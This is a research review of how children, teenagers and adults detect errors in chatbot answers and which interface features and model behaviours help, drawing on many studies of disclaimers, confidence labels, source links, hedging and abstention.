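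About half of the participants first did an exercise meant to make them think about accuracy. They judged whether ten news headlines were true and learned after each one whether they were right. Similar exercises have made adults less willing to share false news, but this one did not significantly affect which pages the adolescents trusted. They may have needed help finding errors more than a reminder that errors matter.

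Younger children depend even more on the surface features of a text. In *Epistemic vigilance online* (Einav, Levey and colleagues, 2020), 48 children aged 8 to 10 saw similar pairs of pages. They favoured the accurate page when the other had typing errors, but not when it had factual errors or exaggerations. According to Brown and Gummerum, the children could find most of the errors when asked to, but did not use them when deciding which page to believe. Typing errors are little help in judging chatbot answers, which rarely contain any.

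In an unfinished University of Michigan study, *Age Related Differences in Children’s Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots*, Bakhtiari and Girouard presented children aged 7 to 14 with two statements from a pair of chatbots, doctors or other adults and asked which one contained an error. Younger children identified the error less often. Exactly one statement was wrong, so a child could not score better just by being more suspicious. But the errors were grammatical, a kind that chatbots seldom make, and the result is preliminary, based on 149 of a planned 288 responses.

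### Errors in chatbots that children built

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. They wrote the chatbot's instructions, set how confident it should sound and how open about its limits, and tried it out. A second model graded the instructions. If they were unclear, vague or inconsistent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it still read well but was materially wrong, with no sign of the change on the screen.

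Ozturk and colleagues studied what children across a wide range of ages thought made a chatbot trustworthy. They don't report how often the children caught errors.

Participants may also have learned something misleading, because the planted errors stopped once the instructions were good enough. One participant, whose chatbot had been hallucinating, added a rule telling it to always double-check information and said that this "helped a lot". With an ordinary chatbot, such a rule doesn't guarantee correct answers, and a user who trusts it may check less.

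Younger participants set their chatbots to sound more confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.7 for children of about 8 or 9, 2.6 for those aged 10 to 13 and 2.3 for those aged 14 to 18. The oldest group made their chatbots more open about their reasoning and limits. This would fit a growing awareness that a confident tone doesn't make an answer correct. However, the youngest group attended a three-week summer programme at school, the middle group a two-day camp and the oldest group an online course. The oldest group also had only 15 members. For these reasons, Ozturk and colleagues treat the age differences as hypotheses.

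Some of the children also judged whether a chatbot was "trustworthy" by something other than the accuracy of its answers. Of the 34 chatbots that 10- to 13-year-olds built around a hobby or for fun, ten were designed to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One child who built one of these and a serious chatbot called both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. A teacher of the youngest group said some pupils would not trust a chatbot based on a story character because the character had eaten a whole picnic. Surveys that ask children whether they trust chatbots may therefore not measure whether the children believe the chatbots' answers.

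### Larger trials

Much larger trials of AI in schools have mainly measured learning. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) describes a two-year randomised trial in which Oreopoulos and Low added the AI tutor Khanmigo to daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools. It also describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which an unrestricted chatbot reduced what high school students learned. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed the harm, but its users learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes.

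These results can't show how many errors students missed. Students may learn less from an unrestricted chatbot because it does their exercises for them, even if every answer is right.

A smaller trial in Taiwan has the same difficulty. According to *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), Yang and colleagues followed 153 high school students through a six-week programming course. Those who used ChatGPT for the last three weeks ended with lower achievement and less belief in their own ability, which Yang and colleagues attributed to unclear explanations, hallucinations and over-reliance. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that adults and college students had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. But without a count of the errors that students saw and noticed, we can only guess how much hallucinations contributed.

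The values of r, c and v for a typical 15-year-old are therefore unknown. To measure them, researchers would need to give many pupils a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers on school subjects, record which answers the pupils rejected, and then let them look things up.

### What teenagers say about their own judgement

In a survey by Oxford University Press, 47% of the young people said they were confident that they could recognise accurate information from AI. This is a share of people, so it measures something different from the 48% of wrong answers that the Estonian students rejected. The survey also did not test whether the confident 47% were any better at recognising accurate information than the rest.

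In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school students and interviewed some teenagers in depth. The interviews suggested that teenagers trust chatbots a good deal and tend to overestimate how well they understand AI. In the French study, a positive attitude to AI and confidence in one's own knowledge were both associated with poorer judgement of ChatGPT's replies.

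In Qiu and colleagues' survey, students with more psychological resilience, the ability to recover from stress and setbacks, trusted chatbots more, so high trust is not simply a sign of vulnerability. These students mostly used chatbots to find information and polish their writing.

Lessons can raise teenagers' confidence without improving their judgement. The Estonian students who read the literacy text felt better informed than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After Ozturk and colleagues' workshops, participants aged 10 to 18 agreed more strongly that they could, for example, identify a made-up answer. They may well have improved, but the study did not compare these ratings with how well they found the planted errors.

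Teenagers also ask chatbots for help that can't be scored against an answer key. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reports on a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot. About two thirds sought advice from one, and nearly half looked for support with their mental health. In *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 22% of adolescents at least occasionally asked AI how to behave, compared with 12% of their parents. Bad advice about a friendship may contain no false statements, so a teenager who is good at finding factual errors could still follow it.

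### Age or knowledge?

Older adolescents in Brown and Gummerum's study were better than younger ones at using errors of meaning to decide which page to trust. This could be because judgement matures with age or because older people know more. If knowledge explains the difference, a 14-year-old who knows a subject well should catch as many errors in it as an adult with the same knowledge.

Brown and Gummerum favour an explanation based on metacognition, a person's awareness of their own thinking. On this view, older adolescents are better at asking themselves whether they know something, and so at noticing when a page contradicts what they know. But the study measured neither metacognition nor knowledge of the topics. The older group also included undergraduates from the University of Warwick, who had already succeeded academically, while the younger group came from two local secondary schools.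 Some of the difference may therefore reflect who took part rather than their age. The younger group read slightly simpler texts in which some of the errors had been changed, so the two groups' error counts are less comparable.

The results for typing errors are evidence against a general improvement in attention with age. The younger group found more of these errors than the older group, perhaps because older adolescents are more used to ignoring unusual spelling online. The older group was better only at finding errors that require thinking about what the text means.

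Knowledge clearly plays some part. Kientz, Yip and their colleagues at the University of Washington argue that mistakes in text are harder for children to detect than visual mistakes because spotting them often requires knowledge of the subject. Their game AI Puzzlers avoids this requirement by using patterns of coloured squares, so a child can see whether an AI's attempt fits the pattern.

University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) describes puzzle game sessions with more than 100 children in grades 3 to 8 and with 21 children aged 6 to 11. Players could ask the AI to explain its solution, and the explanation was often inaccurate even when the solution was right. A child who could see that the solution was correct might still accept a false explanation of it.

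The Estonian experiment shows that students can miss errors even when they are old enough to catch them and have learned the subject. Many evidently did not work through the reasoning or could not do so reliably.

Studies that include adults don't show that the ability to catch errors simply improves with age. Ozturk and colleagues cite an experiment in which school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were, and their scepticism increased with age. They also cite research suggesting that older children are less inclined than younger ones to treat machines as people, but more inclined to believe the information machines provide.

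Trust doesn't rise or fall steadily with age among adults either. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* compared how different generations rated answers from a simulated chatbot. Generation X considered the system more trustworthy, while Generation Z (the youngest adults) and baby boomers tended to rate the answers as less accurate, though lower ratings alone don't show better judgement.

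Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, did find a clear advantage for adults, but in recognizing AI-generated content rather than catching errors. They asked 37 children aged 6 to 10 and 49 adults whether a person or an AI had made various short texts and pictures. The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and the adults 59% of the time. Children who used more technology at home did worse. We can infer little from these results about how the two groups would handle a wrong answer.

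Researchers could separate the effect of age from that of knowledge by giving everyone the same facts first. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a suitable system, in which young children talked to an AI version of a toy and their teachers could insert factual errors into its replies. One lesson asked the children to check the replies against their reading material. If adults and children of different ages did this with the same text, prior knowledge could not explain any remaining difference in the errors they caught, although reading ability might.

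The distinction between age and knowledge may matter less in schoolwork than it seems, because pupils are most likely to ask a chatbot about things they have not yet learned. Even if a 15-year-old caught the same share of errors as an adult with the same knowledge, the 15-year-old would more often be asking as a beginner.

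## Which interface features help?

Designers can add warnings, labels, links and buttons to a chatbot's answer to help users catch errors. A useful feature makes users better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious, or makes checking easy enough that they do it more often.

Several of the largest experiments can't settle whether a feature helps, because they measured how much people trusted an answer but not what they did with it. The more useful experiments recorded decisions about both right and wrong answers. Some of these used models that have since been replaced. The models' age matters less because the researchers chose which answers would be wrong, but users' habits may also have changed. None of the experiments focused on adolescents.

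### Standing disclaimers

A standing disclaimer is a fixed reminder, shown with every answer, that the chatbot can be wrong. It doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it would help mainly by making people check more often (c).

There is little sign that disclaimers or cited sources lead users to verify chatbot answers. In Knor, Reiss and colleagues' *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), 1,417 people in Germany considered AI search answers about the 2024 European elections. Neither feature made them significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, though they chose to do so more often when they already doubted it. The study measured intentions, and actual checking is probably rarer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective among 52 mostly young, well-educated respondents, but it relied on their ratings and did not measure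 whether they had noticed the disclaimer. Denecke and Gabarron's study of health advice likewise found no consistent effect.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is the main exception. In the study, 397 American adults answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right about half the time. One group received plain advice. The other groups received advice with a disclaimer, with highlighting on the words where the model's confidence was lowest, or without the final answer, so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

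The disclaimer began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The results for the logic questions cover only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| Advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
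| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| With the final answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of mistake, and it added little reading time. But each row is based on only about 170 decisions, and the disclaimer did not clearly help with the jars. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Because the disclaimer is the same under every answer, it could raise sensitivity only by making people read the advice more carefully, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

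Any benefit from disclaimers may also fade with repeated use. Bo and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They expect disclaimers to work best for new users and short interactions. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has seen the same disclaimer under thousands of answers, most of them right.

### Confidence labels

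A confidence label can differ from one answer to the next, so it could help users focus their checks on the answers most likely to be wrong. This only works if the labels track accuracy and users respond to them sensibly.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested how 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly respond to chatbot answers. Each participant looked at a screenshot of one chatbot exchange for at least 30 seconds. The question was how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The wrong answers contained serious mistakes. One recommended watering the plant every day, another multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the third gave a starting dose five times too high.

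A control group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw one of these indicators:

- a label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with confident or doubtful wording in the answer

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

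Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5, which corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 0.16. Some participants also saw a confidence indicator that was unrelated to whether the answer was right. They rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and answers marked as low confidence at 3.62, so the indicator changed ratings as much as the answers' actual accuracy did.

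The indicator had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so its effect can be added to that of the answer's correctness. If the indicators had always been wrong, the gap between right and wrong answers would have vanished. If they had always matched the truth, the gap would have roughly doubled to 0.3 points, a sensitivity of about 0.3, so even a perfect label would have left these participants poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they saw a single label from an unfamiliar chatbot and could not learn whether it was reliable. People might give more weight to a label that had proved accurate over many answers.

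No indicator format significantly changed accuracy ratings after Warren and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but participants trusted the chatbot slightly more with a verbal label or source icons than with a percentage. They rated the medical answers less accurate than the others, but the effect of high or low confidence on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics.

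The researchers then told participants whether the answer had been right, and the differences between formats disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by about 0.5 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 if it was wrong. Trust also fell further overall after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may therefore be safer. But in daily use nobody tells users whether each answer was right, so a chatbot can show false confidence many times without losing their trust. If labels are too cautious, users waste time checking right answers and may learn to ignore the labels.

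People also disagree about what "confidence" means. In March 2025 Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, three of them under 18. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. A 23-year-old thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

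These readings lead to different behaviour, because someone who thinks 85% is the chance of a right answer still has a reason to check an important one, while someone who thinks the chatbot has done the checking does not. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, but a percentage can still be read either way. A 17-year-old used the chatbot's stated confidence more sensibly, to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

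Labels can affect decisions as well as ratings. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They used the verdict 63% of the time when the system's stated certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower. As in the larger experiment, the researchers varied the stated certainty independently of whether the verdict was right, so people gained nothing by following it.

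A well-calibrated label would do better, but it would still leave many errors unmarked. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong. The chatbot labels 90 answers "high confidence", of which 3% are wrong, and 10 "low confidence", of which 23% are wrong. A user who checks only the low-confidence answers covers 2.3 of the 5 errors with just 10 checks, but the other 2.7 carry a label that discourages checking. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores.

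### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting marks the words or figures that may be wrong, so the user knows what to check. It could raise both c and v. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment on choosing cars, marking uncertain figures in red doubled the share of people who made the right choice on the hardest question.

Highlighting helped Bo and colleagues' participants less. On the logic questions, it made them reject more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice, though that increase could be due to chance. Their sensitivity hardly changed. On the jars, significantly fewer people fully adopted good advice with highlighting than without it (30% against 47%). The group with highlighting also took longer over the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful than the group without highlighting did.

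The difference probably comes from what the colour marked. In the car experiment, it marked a specific figure that was wrong, and asking again produced the right one. Bo and colleagues highlighted words the model had given a low probability. A word may get a low probability only because several others would have fitted equally well, so the colour may mark a harmless phrase and miss the faulty step in the argument.

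Highlighting also affects how much people trust the whole text. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults search answers taken from Google's AI Overviews. Highlighting uncertain passages in orange made people trust the answers less and less willing to share them. Also highlighting high-certainty passages in green made these drops smaller but did not eliminate them. People who saw highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the results, so they seem to have lost interest in the answers rather than checked them. In contrast, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Do and colleagues in which highlighting text by how factual it was increased trust and made answers easier to validate. A change in trust is useful only if it matches whether the answer is right.

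The unmarked text poses a further risk. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty passage by passage, warns that users may assume someone has checked everything that isn't highlighted. Methods that compare several attempts at an answer can miss errors that the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same false date every time, the date looks certain and isn't highlighted, which can steer users away from checking it.

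### Source links

A link could raise c by making checking quicker, and raise v by leading the user to a page that exposes the error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025) measured how links affect people's decisions. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

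| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.3 |
| An explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 0.2 |
| An explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.1 |

Sensitivity was negative without links because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so participants' intuitions often favoured the wrong answer. Links improved decisions about both right and wrong answers, whereas explanations mostly made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

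The improvement was still modest, partly because few people opened the links. Participants opened links in about 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people who thought aloud as they used ChatGPT opened sources 64% of the time, evidently because a researcher was watching.

Opening a link helped, but participants still failed to reject most wrong answers. They rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened the links and 24% when they didn't. Opening links also reduced the share of right answers they rejected, from 25% to 18%. For those who clicked, v × a (the share of missed errors that checking both reveals and stops) was at most 37%. The links were real and their content mostly accurate, so invented or irrelevant links would presumably do worse. People who clicked may also have differed from the rest in other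 ways, as they spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, about a minute longer than those who didn't click.

Showing links without an explanation is most useful when errors are common. If 5% of answers are wrong and people reject answers at the rates in the table, those who see only links would accept 3.4 wrong answers and reject 25 right ones per 100 answers. Those who also see an explanation would accept 3.8 wrong answers and reject 19 right ones. Leaving out the explanation would therefore prevent less than half an error per 100 answers, but people would reject six more right answers.

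People can also treat a link as proof without opening it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links made participants more confident in their final answers even when the chatbot was wrong. Li and Aral found that references raised trust in search answers about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. Knor and colleagues found that highly credible sources made people less likely to choose to verify an answer. A link to a respected institution can therefore discourage people from checking whether the page supports the claim.

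In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. They usually missed or ignored contradictions that they could have found with simple arithmetic. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often such a feature would make users doubt right answers.

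### Evidence beside the claim

Putting the evidence next to the claim saves the user from opening another page and searching it. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted this, and one liked a design with excerpts because "it's saying exactly which part was taken from the source".

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants assessed eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents they could open in the same window. Far more people read the evidence than usually follow links. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only 3 people never opened any. Participants relied on 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 1.0.

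This is much better than the results with links, but the evidence may not explain all of the difference. Every participant had access to it, so the study had no comparison group without it. Participants were also acting as fact-checkers, which may have made them more careful, and the researchers had told them that the documents were reasonably reliable. The eight claims may also have been easier to judge than Kim and colleagues' questions.

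The process was slow. Sessions averaged 30 minutes, or nearly four minutes per claim including the questionnaires. Participants chose to do more research on 27% of the correct verdicts. This choice had no penalty in the experiment, but it would take time at home.

Explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Among participants who had no real explanation of the verdict, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts. The explanations in this study discussed specific passages from the documents, and some participants noticed when an explanation did not match the text.

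Displayed evidence can mislead people too. Some participants judged a document credible because it contained numbers, although they did not know who had written it. If the system chooses the excerpts, it can also leave out a sentence that contradicts its answer. Excerpts should therefore help most when the chatbot has misreported a page and least when the page itself is wrong.

### Several answers side by side

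An interface could show answers from two chatbots together, so that a disagreement alerts the user to a possible error. People seldom make this comparison themselves. In Warren and colleagues' survey, comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways of checking answers.

The potential benefit is large. Suppose again that the second chatbot is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and that they then give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each is wrong on 5 questions in 100, the possible outcomes are:

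| First chatbot | Second chatbot | Questions in 100 | Do the answers differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 92.5 | No |
| Right | Wrong | 2.5 | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 2.5 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 1.5 | No |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | 1.0 | Yes |

The two chatbots' answers would differ on 6 questions, and the first chatbot would be wrong on 3.5 of them. A user who doubted the first chatbot only when the two disagreed would catch 70% of its errors and doubt fewer than 3% of its right answers. That is a sensitivity of about 2.5, higher than in any of the studies of people reading chatbot answers on their own.

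This calculation depends on the assumed overlap in errors, and the user still has to notice the disagreement in two pages of prose and find out which answer is right. Yazan and colleagues did not test answers shown automatically, because their participants looked for other AI tools themselves. Showing the answers automatically would add reading time, but users would not have to decide whether to check, which is where many stop.

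### Fact-check buttons

A fact-check button lets users request a check without leaving the conversation. It should raise c by making the check almost effortless. Its effect on v depends on how accurate the fact-checking tool is.

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested a verification button with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. It had no checking feature, a small warning icon, a verification button that people had to click to continue, or one they could ignore.

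People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this through the "negative machine heuristic", a belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. People are less likely to apply this belief when an assistant is conversational, so they become less guarded. The warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect.

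Clicking the button lowered the credibility of the false information, but the icon alone did not. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. By comparison, Kim and colleagues' participants opened a link for only a quarter of answers, though the people with the button were testing a new health product and may have been unusually curious about its features.

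All the information in the experiment was false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result. The experiment also measured credibility ratings, not treatment decisions. When the button was optional, people who were already sceptical may have been more likely to click it, which could explain part of their lower ratings.

In ordinary use, the tool would mostly check correct answers. Suppose it detects 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong and the user uses it on every answer, it will flag 4.5 wrong answers and about 4.8 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. A button that shows the evidence as well as a verdict would let users judge the warning for themselves.

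### Thinking before seeing the answer

Interfaces can also ask people to answer a question themselves before they see the chatbot's answer. People can then compare the two answers, which could raise r, and they are less likely to anchor on the chatbot's.

Bo and colleagues had every participant answer before seeing the chatbot's advice, so their experiment can't show how much this step helps, but it does show that the step isn't enough on its own. On the logic questions, when participants who received plain advice had first given an answer different from the chatbot's wrong one, they switched to the chatbot's answer 56% of the time. Most of them had reason to be unsure, since participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. After the advice, they were right 46% of the time. They could have reached 62% by choosing the right answer whenever either they or the chatbot had given it.

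Leaving out the final answer makes people follow the chatbot's reasoning to find out what it recommends. On the logic questions, this led people to reject 63% of wrong advice, up from 44%. They also rejected 42% of right advice, up from 34%, but that increase was not statistically significant.

The drawback is clearer in the jar task, where the advice gave the steps of a calculation but not the result. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the share of people who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%, and the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. Sensitivity was about 0.3 with or without the final answer, so people had simply become less willing to use the advice. They also spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the calculation was worth the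 effort. A student might accept having to finish a calculation in a tutoring program, but someone who wants a quick answer could switch to a chatbot that gives one.

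## Which model behaviours help?

Developers can change the answer itself as well as the screen around it. They can train a model to hedge (express uncertainty in its answer) or to abstain (reply "I don't know" instead of answering). They can also train it to explain its answers in ways that make mistakes easier to see.

Hedging and abstaining affect different steps between the answer and its use. A hedge leaves a wrong answer on the screen for the user to decide what to do about, so it works through r and c. Abstaining withholds the wrong answer before anyone can act on it, which lowers e. Both make the chatbot less useful when its answer would have been right.

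### "I'm not sure, but…"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of hedging, in which 404 American adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in July 2023, half of them wrong, and could also open links or search the web. One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like…").

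The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge said nothing about whether an answer was right. The results for the impersonal form show what such a hedge does:

| How the answer opened | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal hedge | 83% | 52% |

Participants accepted fewer answers after a hedge, whether the answers were right or wrong. The hedge did not help them tell the two apart. Their sensitivity, which measures this ability, was about 1.2 without the hedge and 0.9 with it. The percentages are statistical estimates from an exploratory analysis, so small differences between them mean little.

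Suppose people reacted in the same way to a chatbot that gets 5 answers in 100 wrong:

| When the chatbot hedges | Wrong answers accepted (per 100 answers) | Right answers rejected (per 100 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.4 | 5 |
| Always | 2.6 | 16 |
| Only when it is wrong | 2.6 | 5 |

Constant hedging would stop less than one extra wrong answer and lose 11 right ones. Hedging only the wrong answers would stop just as many wrong answers without losing any right ones. No real model can do that perfectly, but the more closely a model's hedges track its errors, the closer it comes to the bottom row. The middle row may also be too favourable to constant hedging, because people would probably stop noticing a phrase that opened every answer.

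First-person hedges did better than this calculation suggests. On questions the AI got wrong, participants answered correctly 33% of the time when they saw plain answers, 40% when they saw impersonal hedges, and 48% when they saw first-person hedges. On questions the AI got right, all three groups answered correctly 89% to 90% of the time.

Since the hedges were random, they can't have shown participants which answers to doubt. They may have helped by prompting people to look things up. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Any increase in checking would last only as long as people kept responding to the hedges, and users who found that most hedged answers were right would have little reason to do so.

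First-person hedging also made participants less inclined to use the system in future (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for plain answers), and one called it "very non-committal". A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid the form of hedging that worked best.

How a chatbot words its confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between 52% and 68% could therefore be chance, but the difference between 4% and 88% is far too large for that.

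### Constant uncertainty and shorter answers

Participants in a quasi-experiment by Li and colleagues reported few of a chatbot's errors. The researchers therefore changed how the chatbot wrote in a follow-up quasi-experiment with learners. One version always expressed uncertainty, and another gave less wordy replies.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A learner who ignores a chatbot avoids its errors but also misses its correct explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and that learners need help staying engaged with the material when they stop using the chatbot.

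The less wordy chatbot made learners better at detecting errors that contained a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. A reader can find a flaw in an argument without outside knowledge, and a short reply leaves less text to search for it. Shortening a reply does not make a wrong date easier to spot. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at judging them. Shorter answers seem to raise r for logical errors, and unlike hedges, they don't give readers reason to doubt correct answers.

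### Uncertainty about the whole answer, a step or a word

An answer may contain several claims of which only one is doubtful, but a single hedge covers them all. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw one uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the uncertain words shaded in red.

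| What participants saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |
| One score for the answer | 45% | 23% | 0.6 |
| A score for each step | 48% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Uncertain words shaded | 43% | 11% | 1.0 |

None of the three displays significantly changed how often participants chose the right answer, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall, whether it was right or wrong. A designer would expect a warning to reduce agreement, as Kim and colleagues found with hedges in words.

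The most likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the scores were poor guides to error, and giving more detail about them doesn't make them more accurate. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, and they did not select answers for which those estimates were good. They point out that such estimates are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong.

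### When the model declines to answer

One group in Kim and colleagues' experiment had no AI and almost always searched the web instead, so its results give an idea of what abstaining could achieve. On the questions the AI got wrong, this group was right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people who saw the AI's plain answers and 48% for those who saw some first-person hedges. On the questions the AI got right, the group without AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89% for people who saw plain answers.

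If users who got "I don't know" searched as well as this group did, replacing a wrong answer with an abstention would raise their accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Replacing a right answer would lower it by about 11 points. Abstaining would then help whenever:

chance that the answer is wrong > 11 / (11 + 32) ≈ 25%

The threshold would be higher for users who gave up or asked a worse source after an abstention, and lower where a wrong answer could do serious harm. Abstaining is useful only if the model can estimate its own accuracy fairly well, because a model that abstained at random would mostly withhold right answers.

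### Why scoring rewards a guess

Benchmark scoring usually favours guessing over abstaining, and developers choose between models partly by these scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer with errors.

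A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. Kalai and colleagues suggest writing a confidence threshold t into each question and telling the model to answer only if it is more than t sure. The score is then:

- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- minus t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer

With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 3. A model that is 60% sure should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. At 90%, the expected score rises to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

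Some exams for people have used penalties like this, and researchers have long proposed them for AI. Stating the penalty in the question is new. No single penalty suits every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Stating the penalty also lets a test measure whether a model adjusts to it.

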